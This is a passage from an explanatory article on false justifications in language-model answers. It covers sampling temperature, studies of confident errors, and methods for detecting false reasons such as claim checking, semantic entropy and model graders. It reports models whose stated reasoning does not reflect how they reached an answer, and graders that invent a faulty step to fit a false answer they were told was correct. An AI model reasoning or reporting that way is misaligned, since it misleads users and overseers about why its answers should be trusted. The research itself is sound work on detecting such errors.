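Models also correct some errors before using them. In one chain about a chemistry problem, the model gives the mass of a group of atoms as "16 + 13 = 31?", then starts again and correctly gets 16 + 29 = 45. The models checked a recent step about 19 times per chain on average. When a check led to an explicit correction, 84% of the new steps were valid, compared with 64% of the steps they replaced. Because most of the replaced steps were already valid, a correction in the text is not a reliable sign that the earlier step was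 wrong.

The links show how the written argument fits together, which may not be how the model computed its answer. Lee and colleagues compared the links with a more direct measure, in which they blocked the model from reading one step and recorded how much the probabilities of later steps changed. This measure matched the links little better than a rule that connects each step to its nearest neighbours. An error could have influenced the answer even if the argument never uses it, and a premise in the argument may have had little effect.

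The wording of a chain often matters less than it seems to, as the filler test with Gemini suggested. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on answers to mathematics questions. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. A model that the group trained only on correct reasoning still sometimes produced invalid reasoning with a correct solution. Kambhampati hypothesizes that the text makes the model more likely to retrieve a suitable answer, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory.

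It is hard to tell how far this applies to the newest models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that a training quirk in obsolete models caused some earlier results critical of AI reasoning, from researchers at Apple, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. But the Apple work was about accuracy collapsing on certain tasks, not false reasons for correct answers. Outside researchers also cannot easily repeat the tests of reasoning, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer publish their models' raw chains of thought, and a summary may leave out the step that was wrong.

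## What lowering the sampling temperature changes

Some false reasons are partly due to chance. A model may give the right date the highest probability, but random sampling may still pick a wrong one. Lowering the temperature makes this rarer, which is why prompting guides often recommend a low setting for factual work. But if a wrong date has the highest probability, lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to produce it.

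### The formula

Before each token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the temperature enters at this point. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, give it in a form equivalent to this one:

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

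Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The sum Σ runs over every token j in the vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities, pᵢ. For other temperatures, it is easier to start from those:

P(token i) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the program squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so programs use greedy decoding instead, which always takes the most probable token.

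Suppose a model is explaining why a whale is a mammal and is about to give the year Linnaeus first classed whales as mammals. The right year is 1758, but the model also gives some probability to 1735, the false date in the earlier whale reply, and to 1753, when Linnaeus published a famous book on plants. For simplicity, each year is a single token, and these three are the only possible tokens. The probabilities are invented.

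In the first case, the model gives 0.45 to 1735, 0.35 to 1758 (the right year) and 0.20 to 1753. A wrong year can come first just because it appears more often near the name in training text. At a temperature of 0.5, the squares of these probabilities are 0.2025, 0.1225 and 0.04, which add up to 0.365, so the chance of the right year is 0.1225/0.365, or about 34%. In the second case, the model gives 0.45 to 1758 and 0.35 to 1735, so the chance of the right year at the same temperature is 0.2025/0.365, or about 55%.

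| Temperature | Chance of 1758 if the model prefers 1735 | Chance of 1758 if the model prefers 1758 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 39% |
| 1 | 35% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 26% | 71% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

The middle column hardly changes at first because the right year loses probability to 1735 but gains almost as much from 1753. Once 1753 has little probability left, the right year's probability falls quickly. A low temperature therefore removes errors that come from sampling an unlikely answer, but makes the model repeat errors that were already its most likely answers.

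The final answer may not depend on the temperature. If the model gives "yes, a whale is a mammal" a probability of 0.99, it will write "yes" almost every time at any setting in the table. In the first case, greedy decoding therefore produces the correct answer with the same false date in every reply.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which does not always produce the most probable sentence. For example, a model might begin its explanation with "Linnaeus" with probability 0.6 and with "Whales" with probability 0.4. After "Linnaeus", it writes one of two sentences that differ in their dates, each with probability 0.5. After "Whales", it continues "nurse their young" with probability 0.9. The sentence about nursing is the most probable, at 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%, compared with 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% for each sentence about Linnaeus. Greedy decoding never writes it, because it always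 starts with "Linnaeus".

The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists greedy decoding and low temperatures among the possible causes of hallucination. It argues that both favour the associations the model learned in training, including wrong ones, and can amplify them from one step to the next.

### Why average accuracy changes so little

At temperature 0, a model's accuracy on a test is the share of questions for which its most probable answer is right. At temperature 1, its accuracy is the average probability it assigns to the right answer. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often the model's most probable answer is right.

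For a well-calibrated model, the usual advice to lower the temperature is sound. Take many questions on which such a model gives its three candidate answers probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Because it is calibrated, its first choice is right on 45% of them, its second on 35% and its third on 20%. Greedy decoding therefore scores 45%, while drawing at temperature 1 scores

0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 36.5%

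The accuracy gain from lowering the temperature shrinks as the model becomes more certain. With two candidates at 0.95 and 0.05, greedy decoding scores 95% and sampling from those probabilities scores 90.5%. If the model's first choices are right less often than their assigned probabilities, the gain can disappear or become a loss.

Most measured differences are smaller than this. Renze and Guven gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, a multiple-choice exam of 100 questions on subjects from mathematics to medicine. The models answered each question ten times at every temperature from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and reasoned step by step before choosing. None of the nine showed a statistically significant change in accuracy, nor did GPT-3.5 on a larger exam of 1,000 questions (p = 0.403). Above a temperature of 1, GPT-3.5's text quickly became incoherent, and its accuracy reached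 zero at about 1.6.

Results for single questions changed much more than the average. At temperature 0, the models tended to get a question right in all ten attempts or in none, while at higher temperatures they got more questions right in only some attempts. GPT-3.5's results differed significantly on two of the ten subject exams, and Renze and Guven attribute both differences to this all-or-nothing pattern. They still recommend temperature 0 for solving problems, because it makes results easier to reproduce without lowering accuracy.

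Newer models give a similar result. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions about facts on which published sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. A model had to answer from memory and got full credit only if it gave both versions. The researchers ran four open models at temperatures 0 and 1 and kept everything else the same.

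| Model | Both versions given, at 1 | Both versions given, at 0 | Failed, at 1 | Failed, at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16.00% | 15.81% | 27.79% | 26.69% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.66% | 20.93% | 23.03% | 22.67% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.67% | 22.49% | 24.41% | 23.03% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.79% | 11.33% | 29.52% | 30.44% |

Lowering the temperature to 0 never changed the share of replies earning full credit by more than half a percentage point, and none of those changes was significant. A reply failed if it gave neither version or included a wrong one. Three of the four models failed slightly less often at temperature 0, and the fourth failed slightly more often.

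Small models may be more sensitive to temperature. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) scored how closely models' answers matched a reference answer at four temperatures. Most scores varied by at most 0.02, but on one dataset the score of Falcon-7B, an older model, fell from 0.60 at temperature 0 to 0.47 at temperature 1.

### Two studies that found an effect

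In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) report that accuracy falls steadily as the temperature rises. They tested five models, from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4o mini, on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered every question ten times at each temperature from 0.2 to 2.0. Some of the smaller models lost more than 60% of their accuracy.

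But Fastowski and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly at temperature 0, 1,000 for each model and dataset. Accuracy therefore started at about 100% and could only fall. In the example with the three years, they would keep the case in which the model's most likely answer is 1758 and discard the one in which it is 1735. This excluded every question on which a higher temperature might sometimes turn a wrong answer into a right one. They chose the questions this way to measure how firmly a model holds a fact that it already gets right. The experiment does that well, but it cannot show which temperature gives the most accurate answers overall. The temperatures tested also go up to 2.0, well past the point at which GPT-3.5 became incoherent in the earlier study.

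Their comparison of different kinds of fact is more useful for judging justifications. Higher temperatures affected numbers least and names of people most. Fastowski and colleagues suggest this is because a name usually takes more tokens than a number, so there are more chances to draw a wrong one. If so, as the temperature rises, a model should start getting the name of a study's author wrong before it gets the year wrong.

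Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Roig, who works for the company Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A program filled a database with invented facts and generated documents from it, so the right answers were known without a human or AI judge. Each model received about 32,000 tokens of these documents, and some also received 128,000 or 200,000. Some questions were traps about people and things that did not appear in the documents, and any specific answer to these counted as a fabrication. Roig ran every test eight times at each of the temperatures 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.

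Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware (60%). A temperature above 0 gave the least fabrication in 48 of them (53%). Roig concludes in the abstract that higher temperatures reduce fabrication "for the majority of models".

This overstates the result in two ways. The 53% is a share of combinations, and one model can account for several of them. More importantly, Roig compares temperature 0 with the best of three other settings. If temperature made no difference, 0 would have the lowest fabrication rate only about a quarter of the time. It had the lowest rate in 42 of the 90 combinations, or 47%, so it may well have been the best single choice for avoiding fabrication too. The study does show that 0 is not always best, and that a team using a particular model should test several settings.

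Changing the temperature also had a small effect, rarely moving a model's overall accuracy by more than 3 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more. With the shortest documents and each model's best settings, fabrication rates ranged from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 78.3% for Granite 4.0 H Tiny.

### Errors that a low temperature cannot remove

A wrong answer can be a model's most likely output even when the model gives the right one in other circumstances. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in seven models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They first checked that a model could answer a question, requiring the exact answer once with greedy decoding and five more times at a temperature of 0.5. They then put the same question after a different introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two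 students, Alice and Bob, are taking a hard test. If the model then gave a wrong answer with greedy decoding, the researchers measured its certainty.

One study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and how much the meaning varied when the model answered repeatedly. For each measure, it used the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the certainty threshold. These confident errors were fairly consistent across the two prompt introductions. On a set of trivia questions, one model's confident errors overlapped by 28%, compared with about 5% for random selections of its errors.

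Post-training seems to make the problem worse. With the child's introduction, about 20% of Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the developer's instruction-tuned version, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.9. If a wrong token has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises it to at least 0.988. Raising the temperature would not help much either, because the right answer starts with a probability of at most 0.1 and shares any gain with all the other wrong tokens.

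The Alice-and-Bob version describes Alice as the smarter student and says that Bob, who answers the questions, only needs to pass. A model that continues this story might write a wrong answer because it suits Bob, which would not be much of a failure of knowledge. The child's request has no such character, but it also produced confident errors. Simhi and colleagues chose both introductions because they expected them to cause errors, so the percentages do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

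*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured how temperature affects confident errors in a Mistral and a Qwen model. At temperatures up to 0.5, 82% to 86% of repeated replies contained the same wrong name. At 0.7, the share was 68.4% for Mistral and 72.3% for Qwen, and the right name appeared in fewer than 7.1% of replies. At 1.0, the wrong name became less common, but the replies became incoherent rather than correct. These rates do not apply to errors in general, because the errors were selected for their confidence and such errors are bound to recur often.

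The user's prompt can also make a false statement probable. *Multi-Model Assurance Analysis* (Omar et al., 2025) tested six models on 300 fictional, physician-checked patient cases, each with one made-up detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist. A reply counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the made-up detail. Medical Economics (2025) reported that the models often did so with confident explanations. Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82%, depending on the model and the prompt. Adding an instruction designed to prevent such errors cut the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature made no significant difference. The formula would suggest this result, because once a case mentions a test, an explanation of that test is a likely continuation.

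An earlier study of legal questions also found many errors under greedy decoding. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models direct questions about randomly chosen US federal court cases, generally at temperature 0. ChatGPT running on GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time, and Llama 2 88%. These models are now old, and the rates do not show whether a higher temperature would have led to more hallucinations.

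### Repeatable output is not true output

A reader who asks the same question twice and gets the same date may take the agreement as confirmation. At temperature 0 it confirms nothing, because the second reply repeats the same choices. (Comparing replies can help to detect errors, but only if the temperature is high enough for them to differ.)

Engineers at Trane Technologies, which uses language models to diagnose faults in heating and cooling systems, make the same distinction. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) want procedures that give consistent results, because a system that explains the same fault differently each time is hard to use. They accept that a lower temperature reduces this variation, but they do not count it as a way to reduce hallucinations because it cannot correct missing, outdated or wrong associations in the model.

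Even at temperature 0, a model can give different replies to the same prompt. Dahl and colleagues note that details of how a model is built and run can still cause variation. In Roig's tests at this setting, Qwen3 235B-A22B had a fabrication rate of 24.0% on one server and 21.6% on another of the same type. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, which may change all the text that follows.

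Greedy decoding can also trap a model in a loop. If the most probable continuation of a phrase is the same phrase, the model keeps repeating it, whereas an occasional less probable token would break the loop. Roig counted replies that ran to the maximum length without ending. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B failed to end its reply on 14.1% of questions at temperature 0 and 2.1% at temperature 1. With 200,000 tokens, the rates for GLM 4.7 were 2.59% and 0.05%.

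Many users cannot choose the temperature. Chatbot apps rarely offer the setting, and some developers also withhold it from programmers. OpenAI's o1, for example, launched in 2024 with the temperature fixed at 1. Renze and Guven included only models whose temperature they could set. Users of open models can choose any value, but the developers often recommend a fairly high one. In their main tests, Pan and colleagues used the recommended values, which were 1.0 for Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, and 0.6 for OLMo 3.

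### What happens to the justification

Nearly all of these experiments score answers, so how temperature affects justifications is less well measured. In Renze and Guven's tests, the models' text varied more as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, although accuracy hardly changed. They compared the wording of the replies but did not check whether the reasons were true.

Even a count of false claims could miss a change. Suppose that a justification contains ten details, each with one right version and one wrong version. For nine of them, the model gives the right version a probability of 0.95. For the tenth, it gives the right version 0.45 and the wrong one 0.55. If the details do not affect one another, the results are:

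| Temperature | Justifications with no false detail | Average number of false details |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |

Replies average one false detail at both temperature 0 and temperature 1. At temperature 1, the errors vary from one reply to the next, and some replies have none. At temperature 0, every reply has the same single false detail. The intermediate temperature does best here because it removes most of the unlucky draws and still leaves the correct version of the tenth detail a fair chance of being sampled. With other probabilities, temperature 0 or 1 could be best.

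The closest thing to a measurement comes from résumés rather than explanations of answers. In *Grounded Optimization* (Indukuri and Agrawal, 2026), GPT-4.1-nano rewrote 25 fictional résumés to suit job advertisements, and a program counted the errors, mostly false details that the model had added. Without any safeguards, the model averaged 2.48 errors per résumé at temperature 0, 2.12 at 0.3, 1.72 at 0.7 and 1.80 at 1. The counts varied so much between résumés that the lower averages at higher temperatures could easily be due to chance.

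The errors at temperature 0 seem to be text to which the model assigned high probability. Of the 62 that the program found, 55 involved a cloud-computing provider that the original job description in the résumé did not mention. At temperature 1 there were 36 such errors. Several of the advertisements asked for experience with particular providers, which would make those names probable whether or not the applicant had used them.

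With instructions against inventing details and several automatic checks in place, the pattern reversed, and errors rose from 0.12 per résumé at temperature 0 to 0.24 at temperature 1. This is also weak evidence, because the totals across all 25 résumés were only three errors and six. But a low temperature plausibly helps more once the prompt has made the truthful version the most probable one. In one case at temperature 1, the model wrote that a bank analyst had used vector databases for semantic search between 2017 and 2019, several years before the date Indukuri and Agrawal give for that practice. It did not make this mistake at temperature 0.

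## Ways of finding and reducing false claims in explanations

Finding a false reason requires comparing the reply with something else, such as a published source, more replies from the same model, or a second model's judgement, because no temperature setting separates true claims from false ones.

### Checking claims one at a time

Claim-by-claim checking works much like HalluHard's citation checks. Software splits a finished justification into single claims and searches for evidence on each, and a model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Three sentences of the whale reply would come out like this:

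| Claim after splitting | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linnaeus classed whales as mammals in 1735. | His 1735 edition lists whales as fish, and his 1758 edition lists them as mammals. | Contradicted |
| The Hartwell Marine Survey found that 87% of biologists agree that whales are mammals. | None | Not found |
| Whales live in family groups. | Studies of killer whales and sperm whales describe family groups. | Supported |

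The third claim passes, even though it is no reason to think that a whale is a mammal. This method checks whether each claim is true, not whether it supports the answer, so a justification made up of true but irrelevant remarks would get a perfect score.

Errors can occur at each stage. To split the reply, the model had to replace "them" with "whales" and work out what the biologists agree about. *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers about veterinary medicine, reports a manual check that found faults in 11 of 120 split passages. Most were minor, such as a slight change of meaning, and correcting them barely changed the scores. Splitting too little can be worse. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that models sometimes accepted a compound claim when the evidence supported only part of it. For example, a model might accept the false date because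 a source confirms that Linnaeus classed whales as mammals, even though the source gives no year.

Modern models are fairly good at comparing a claim with evidence. In *FineVerify* (2026), human reviewers agreed with 114 of 118 judgements by GPT-5-mini and 142 of 148 by Gemini 3 Flash. The reviewers looked at the evidence the search had found, so these figures do not count cases where the search missed the right source. Small models make cruder mistakes. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) describes a verifier with one billion parameters that sometimes mistook shared words for support. For example, a page about the 1735 edition would contain "Linnaeus", "whales" and "1735" even though it refutes the claim.

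A checker also needs a rule for claims it finds no sources for. The system in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) flags a reasoning step as a factual error if sources conflict or are absent, and lets the user review it. This rule would flag the Hartwell survey, but it would also flag true claims that few web pages mention.

Most of these systems check finished text. *CheckRLM* (2026) instead extracts claims from each paragraph while the model is still reasoning, so it can correct an error before later steps rely on it.

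### Comparing repeated replies

If no reliable source is available, a program can ask the model the same question several times, at a temperature high enough for the replies to differ. Facts that the model has learned well tend to recur, while invented details tend to change, as Kalai's three birthdays did. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared many versions of this method on long answers. In one of the simplest, a program splits a reply into claims, and a model estimates how likely it is that each of m further replies entails each claim. A claim's score is the average:

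score = (1/m) × Σⱼ P(reply j entails the claim)

Suppose ten further replies all mention that whales nurse their young, and none mentions the Hartwell survey. The first claim scores close to 1 and the second close to 0, so the program flags the second. This simple score did at least as well as more complicated ones. Scoring single claims generally worked better than scoring whole sentences, and removing the low-scoring claims made long answers considerably more factual.

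The score counts a reply that omits a claim as disagreeing with it, which lowers the scores of true details that the model seldom mentions. Bouchard and colleagues also tested a version that lowers the score only when another reply contradicts the claim. With that version, rare true details would keep their scores, but so would the Hartwell survey, since a reply that never mentions the survey does not contradict it. Another version turns the claim into a question, such as when Linnaeus first classed whales as mammals, and compares the model's answers to that question.

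*Semantic entropy* measures how much such answers disagree. A program groups the answers by meaning, so that "1758" and "in the year 1758" count as the same answer, and calculates

SE = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If five of ten answers give 1758, three give 1735 and two give 1753, the entropy is about 1.03. If all ten give different years it is 2.30, and if they all agree it is 0. A detector flags answers with high entropy.

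Disagreement is not always a sign of error. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) mentions the question of how many people sit on a criminal jury, to which 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable answers because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

The more serious problem is that replies can agree on a wrong answer. If a model gives a false date with probability 0.9 each time, all ten replies will contain it about 35% of the time. At 0.99, all ten will contain it about 90% of the time. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* found confident errors of this kind, and the surname experiment showed how a strong association can cause them.

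Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, sampled answers from four models on seven sets of questions, usually ten answers per question. Among the questions that led to hallucinations, 39% to 99%, depending on the dataset, had answers that all fell into one group, giving an entropy of zero. The answers in a group were not always identical, because the program grouped them by numerical similarity, which can be very high for two answers that differ by one digit. When GPT-5.4 read amounts from handwritten cheques, standard semantic entropy did no better than chance, while a version that kept finer differences between answers did much better.

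The researchers then added a second signal, the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens, which some developers supply along with the text. A model may write the same wrong year ten times but give it a lower probability than years it has learned well. They trained classifiers on both signals and compared 13 methods by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random hallucinated answer as more uncertain than a random correct one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For GPT-5.4 on finance and law questions, semantic entropy alone scored 0.51 and the combined classifiers about 0.71, though a simpler score based only on token probabilities reached 0.72.

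The combined approach was best or tied for best in 11 of 26 model-dataset combinations, and within 0.05 of the best in 20. It needs labelled examples of hallucinations from the same kind of task, which a new user may not have. Confident errors remain a problem even with the second signal. Among questions where the model hallucinated and its answers fell into one group, 21% to 56%, depending on the dataset, had a lower token-based score than the typical correct case.

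Comparing replies also doesn't help with irrelevant reasons. If whales and families are strongly linked in the training text, the remark about family groups will recur across replies and look reliable.

### Grading by another model

A second language model can read the question and the justification and judge whether the reasoning is sound. Unlike the previous methods, this can test support as well as factuality. Mang and colleagues used such a grader in training to reward sound solutions. However, the grader is also a language model and may accept a reason because it sounds right.

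In *LogicGraph* (2026), one solution drew a conclusion from two facts but left out the rule connecting them to it. A formal verifier, which accepts only what follows from the stated premises, rejected the step, but the model graders passed it, apparently because they filled in the missing rule. *C2-Faith* (2026) found that o4-mini was better at catching altered steps when they contained concrete mathematics, such as fractions or sums, which is less common in ordinary prose explanations.

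One remedy is to give the grader an expert's reasoning to compare with. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, collected 500 difficult medical questions, and ten medical experts wrote out the reasoning steps for each. Twelve models answered the questions and explained their answers. For each expert step, GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the model's explanation supported it. The score is

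score = expert steps supported by the explanation / all expert steps

Compared with the judgements of human experts, the grader had an average precision of 0.849 and recall of 0.839, meaning that experts agreed with about 85% of the reasoning it credited, and it credited about 84% of the reasoning they accepted. Zhou and colleagues describe two kinds of disagreement. In the first, the grader credited a line of reasoning that the model had tried and later rejected. In the second, it marked information as missing although the experts found the essential elements in the explanation.

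The expert steps brought the grader's scores much closer to the experts' scores. Experts gave the explanations of one model, Med42-70B, an average score of 0.453, while the grader gave them 0.482 with the steps and 0.823 without. Grading a set of answers with GPT-4o-mini took about 52 minutes and $0.80, compared with about 62 hours for the experts. These figures don't include the work of writing the steps.

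The formula only counts how many of the expert's steps appear, so an explanation that includes them all and adds an invented clinical trial can still get full marks. Checking each claim would be more likely to catch the invented trial.

Most questions come without an expert's reasoning. The "Right for Wrong Reason" test in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* tested ten models without such reasoning, measuring how well they recognised their own deliberately false explanations of correct answers. The average score was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which corresponds to recognising the fault about 79% of the time. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05.

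The scores don't establish that GPT-4o is the better grader, because the same model wrote and judged each text. A low score could mean that the model missed the fault or that it failed to write a false explanation. The question to the evaluator also named the fault to look for, which may have helped models that tend to say yes. In the paper's clinical data, models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had identified.

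A related test used correct answers with incomplete explanations. The average was −0.08, slightly worse than chance, possibly in part because "incomplete" is hard to define. In the paper's example, the question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the explanation is that 11 is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. The paper treats this explanation as incomplete, but it is sufficient, because every composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3.

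*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents a test set in which human experts identified the flaws in the reasoning. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics and science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. A grader has to decide whether the reasoning is sound and, if it is not, explain what is wrong. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o was close to the best models at judging soundness but well behind them at explaining the flaws. A grader can therefore correctly reject an explanation but misidentify its flaw.

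For each of the 648 programs in the programming dataset, GPT-4 wrote one argument that the program works and one that it does not. Annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments for the correct verdict. The researchers had deliberately included hundreds of programs with bugs that GPT-4 had missed, so this figure does not show how often such problems would occur in an ordinary sample of programs. For those programs, the researchers prompted GPT-4 to explain the bug, and it had to argue for a correct verdict that it had not reached itself.

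Faulty arguments for correct verdicts were also the hardest to diagnose. Human experts' descriptions of the fault matched the reference 59.6% of the time when the argument reached the wrong verdict, but only 26.4% when it reached the right one. The models did poorly on this task too. The experts agreed so rarely that some of the faults may be matters of opinion.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to tell the grader the correct answer. The test used 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for very hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. Eight models graded the solutions with and without the correct answer, and were warned that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

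When graders were given the correct answer, they flagged 29.9 percentage points more of the solutions that had reached a wrong answer. Among the 24 solutions with a correct answer but a false step, the share flagged fell by 8.3 points, which could be chance. This set is small, and the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24, but there is no sign that knowing the answer helped graders find the false steps.

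In a second experiment, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the graders a false answer and told them it was correct. When the false answer matched a faulty solution's own answer, the share of faulty solutions the graders flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. When it contradicted a sound solution's answer, the share of sound solutions they flagged was 58.0 points higher. In 82.9% of these newly flagged cases, the graders blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, giving a false reason to fit the answer they had been told was correct.

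### Keeping the steps that solutions share

In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) generate several solutions and write a new one from what those solutions have in common, whereas the methods described so far look for faults in an existing justification. The idea is that sound steps tend to recur across solutions more often than mistakes do.

The CRAFT system first has a model write five solutions. A program finds the terms that many steps share and removes steps that contain unusually few of them. The model then turns each solution into a graph, in which the steps are points and the logical relations between them are links. The program merges the five graphs and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1, averaged over all five solutions. It removes links with a weight below 0.3, and the model writes a new solution that follows the remaining links. A link that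 appears in only one of the five solutions can have a weight of at most 0.2, so the program always removes it, even if it is a good idea that the other four solutions lack.

Ling and colleagues compared CRAFT with 12 alternatives, using two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on two sets of logic problems and two of competition mathematics. CRAFT had the most accurate final answers in seven of the eight combinations of model and problem set. With Gemini on OlympiadBench, one of the mathematics sets, it got 73.4% right, compared with 65.8% for the next best method and 63.8% for taking the most common of ten answers.

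Sharing may explain only part of this gain. When CRAFT had a single solution, and so nothing to compare, accuracy fell in seven of the eight combinations, but by at most 6.1 points, and by only 1.8 points on OlympiadBench with Gemini. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from reorganising and rewriting the solution. The evidence that the reasons improved is weaker than the evidence that the answers did. An automatic scoring system rated the new solutions higher, but it used measures such as grammar and how closely each step matched the problem, which are poor tests of whether a step is valid.

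Ling and colleagues acknowledge that a common step can still be wrong, especially on hard problems where many solutions make the same mistake. In the Putnam example, five solutions might each try a few values for n = 2, find none that work, and conclude that n = 1 is the only possibility. The final answer would be correct, but the unproved step would remain because all five solutions share it.

### What the methods cost

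| Method | Typical cost | Fault it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim checking | Searches and model calls for every claim | A true but irrelevant reason |
| Comparing replies | About ten extra replies, plus the comparisons | A false claim that the model repeats |
| Model grader without expert steps | As little as one model call | A plausible step that does not follow |
| Model grader with expert steps | One short judgement per step, after experts have written the steps | An invented detail added to sound reasoning |
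| Shared steps | About 18 model calls per problem | A mistake that most solutions share |

Of CRAFT's 18 calls, five produce solutions, five produce graphs and about eight produce the steps of the new solution. A vote among ten solutions takes 10 or 11 calls. Claim-by-claim checking can take more work than either. HalluHard allows up to five rounds of searching per claim, so a justification with ten claims could need 50 rounds.

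A system can save money by checking only the claims that matter most to the answer, and CheckRLM prioritizes facts relevant to the question. For the whale reply, such a system might check the sentence about nursing and skip the one about Linnaeus. The answer would be well supported, but the reader would still see the wrong date.

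## How false reasons affect trust in the answer and the model

A reader who finds a false claim in a justification still has to decide whether to believe the answer. The whale reply was correct despite its invented survey, while GPT-4's false factorisation of 9,677 accompanied a wrong answer. How much a false reason should count against an answer depends on how often such reasons appear with wrong answers compared with right ones.

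### False reasons are more common with wrong answers

Ye and Durrett measured this in 2022, in models that are now mainly of historical interest. When InstructGPT's explanations disagreed with the passage, its answers were mostly wrong. For 250 artificial puzzles that the model answered before explaining, the paper's percentages work out to these numbers of replies:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
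|---|---|---|
| Explanation agrees with the passage | 120 | 9 |
| Explanation disagrees with the passage | 17 | 104 |

The answer was right in 93% of the replies whose explanation agreed with the passage and in 14% of the others. Whether the explanation entailed the answer mattered much less. All but 12 explanations entailed the answer, and 56% of those answers were right, compared with 55% of answers overall.

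Ye and Durrett used this link to improve the model's answers. A program checked InstructGPT's five most likely answers to each puzzle in turn and picked the first whose explanation agreed with the passage. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

These puzzles are an unusually easy case. The passage states every relevant fact in a short sentence, so a program can check an explanation by looking for exact matches, and the researchers designed the puzzles to have no shortcuts to the answer. On harder questions about longer passages, when the model explained first, its answer was right in only 76% of replies with a factual explanation and 6% of replies with a non-factual one. The researchers balanced these questions between ones the model usually got right and ones it got wrong, so the percentages would be different for an ordinary set.

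Doctors found a similar pattern in GPT-4's medical reasoning. *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on diagnosis questions from the US medical licensing exam, with the multiple-choice options removed. GPT-4 had to list possible diagnoses and then narrow them down. Two physicians read the first 100 of GPT-4's rationales without seeing the question, the correct answer or the grade. They found false logic or inaccuracies in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right answers.

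The 65% figure is based on few cases. GPT-4 answered 78% of the whole set correctly with this prompt, so if the first 100 questions were typical, only about 22 of its answers to them were wrong. The figures for right answers are also inconsistent. The paper gives an average of 0.11 inaccuracies per rationale, but if 18% of rationales contained at least one, the average must be at least 0.18. The physicians had not seen the questions, so they could not have noticed if GPT-4 had added a symptom to the patient's history.

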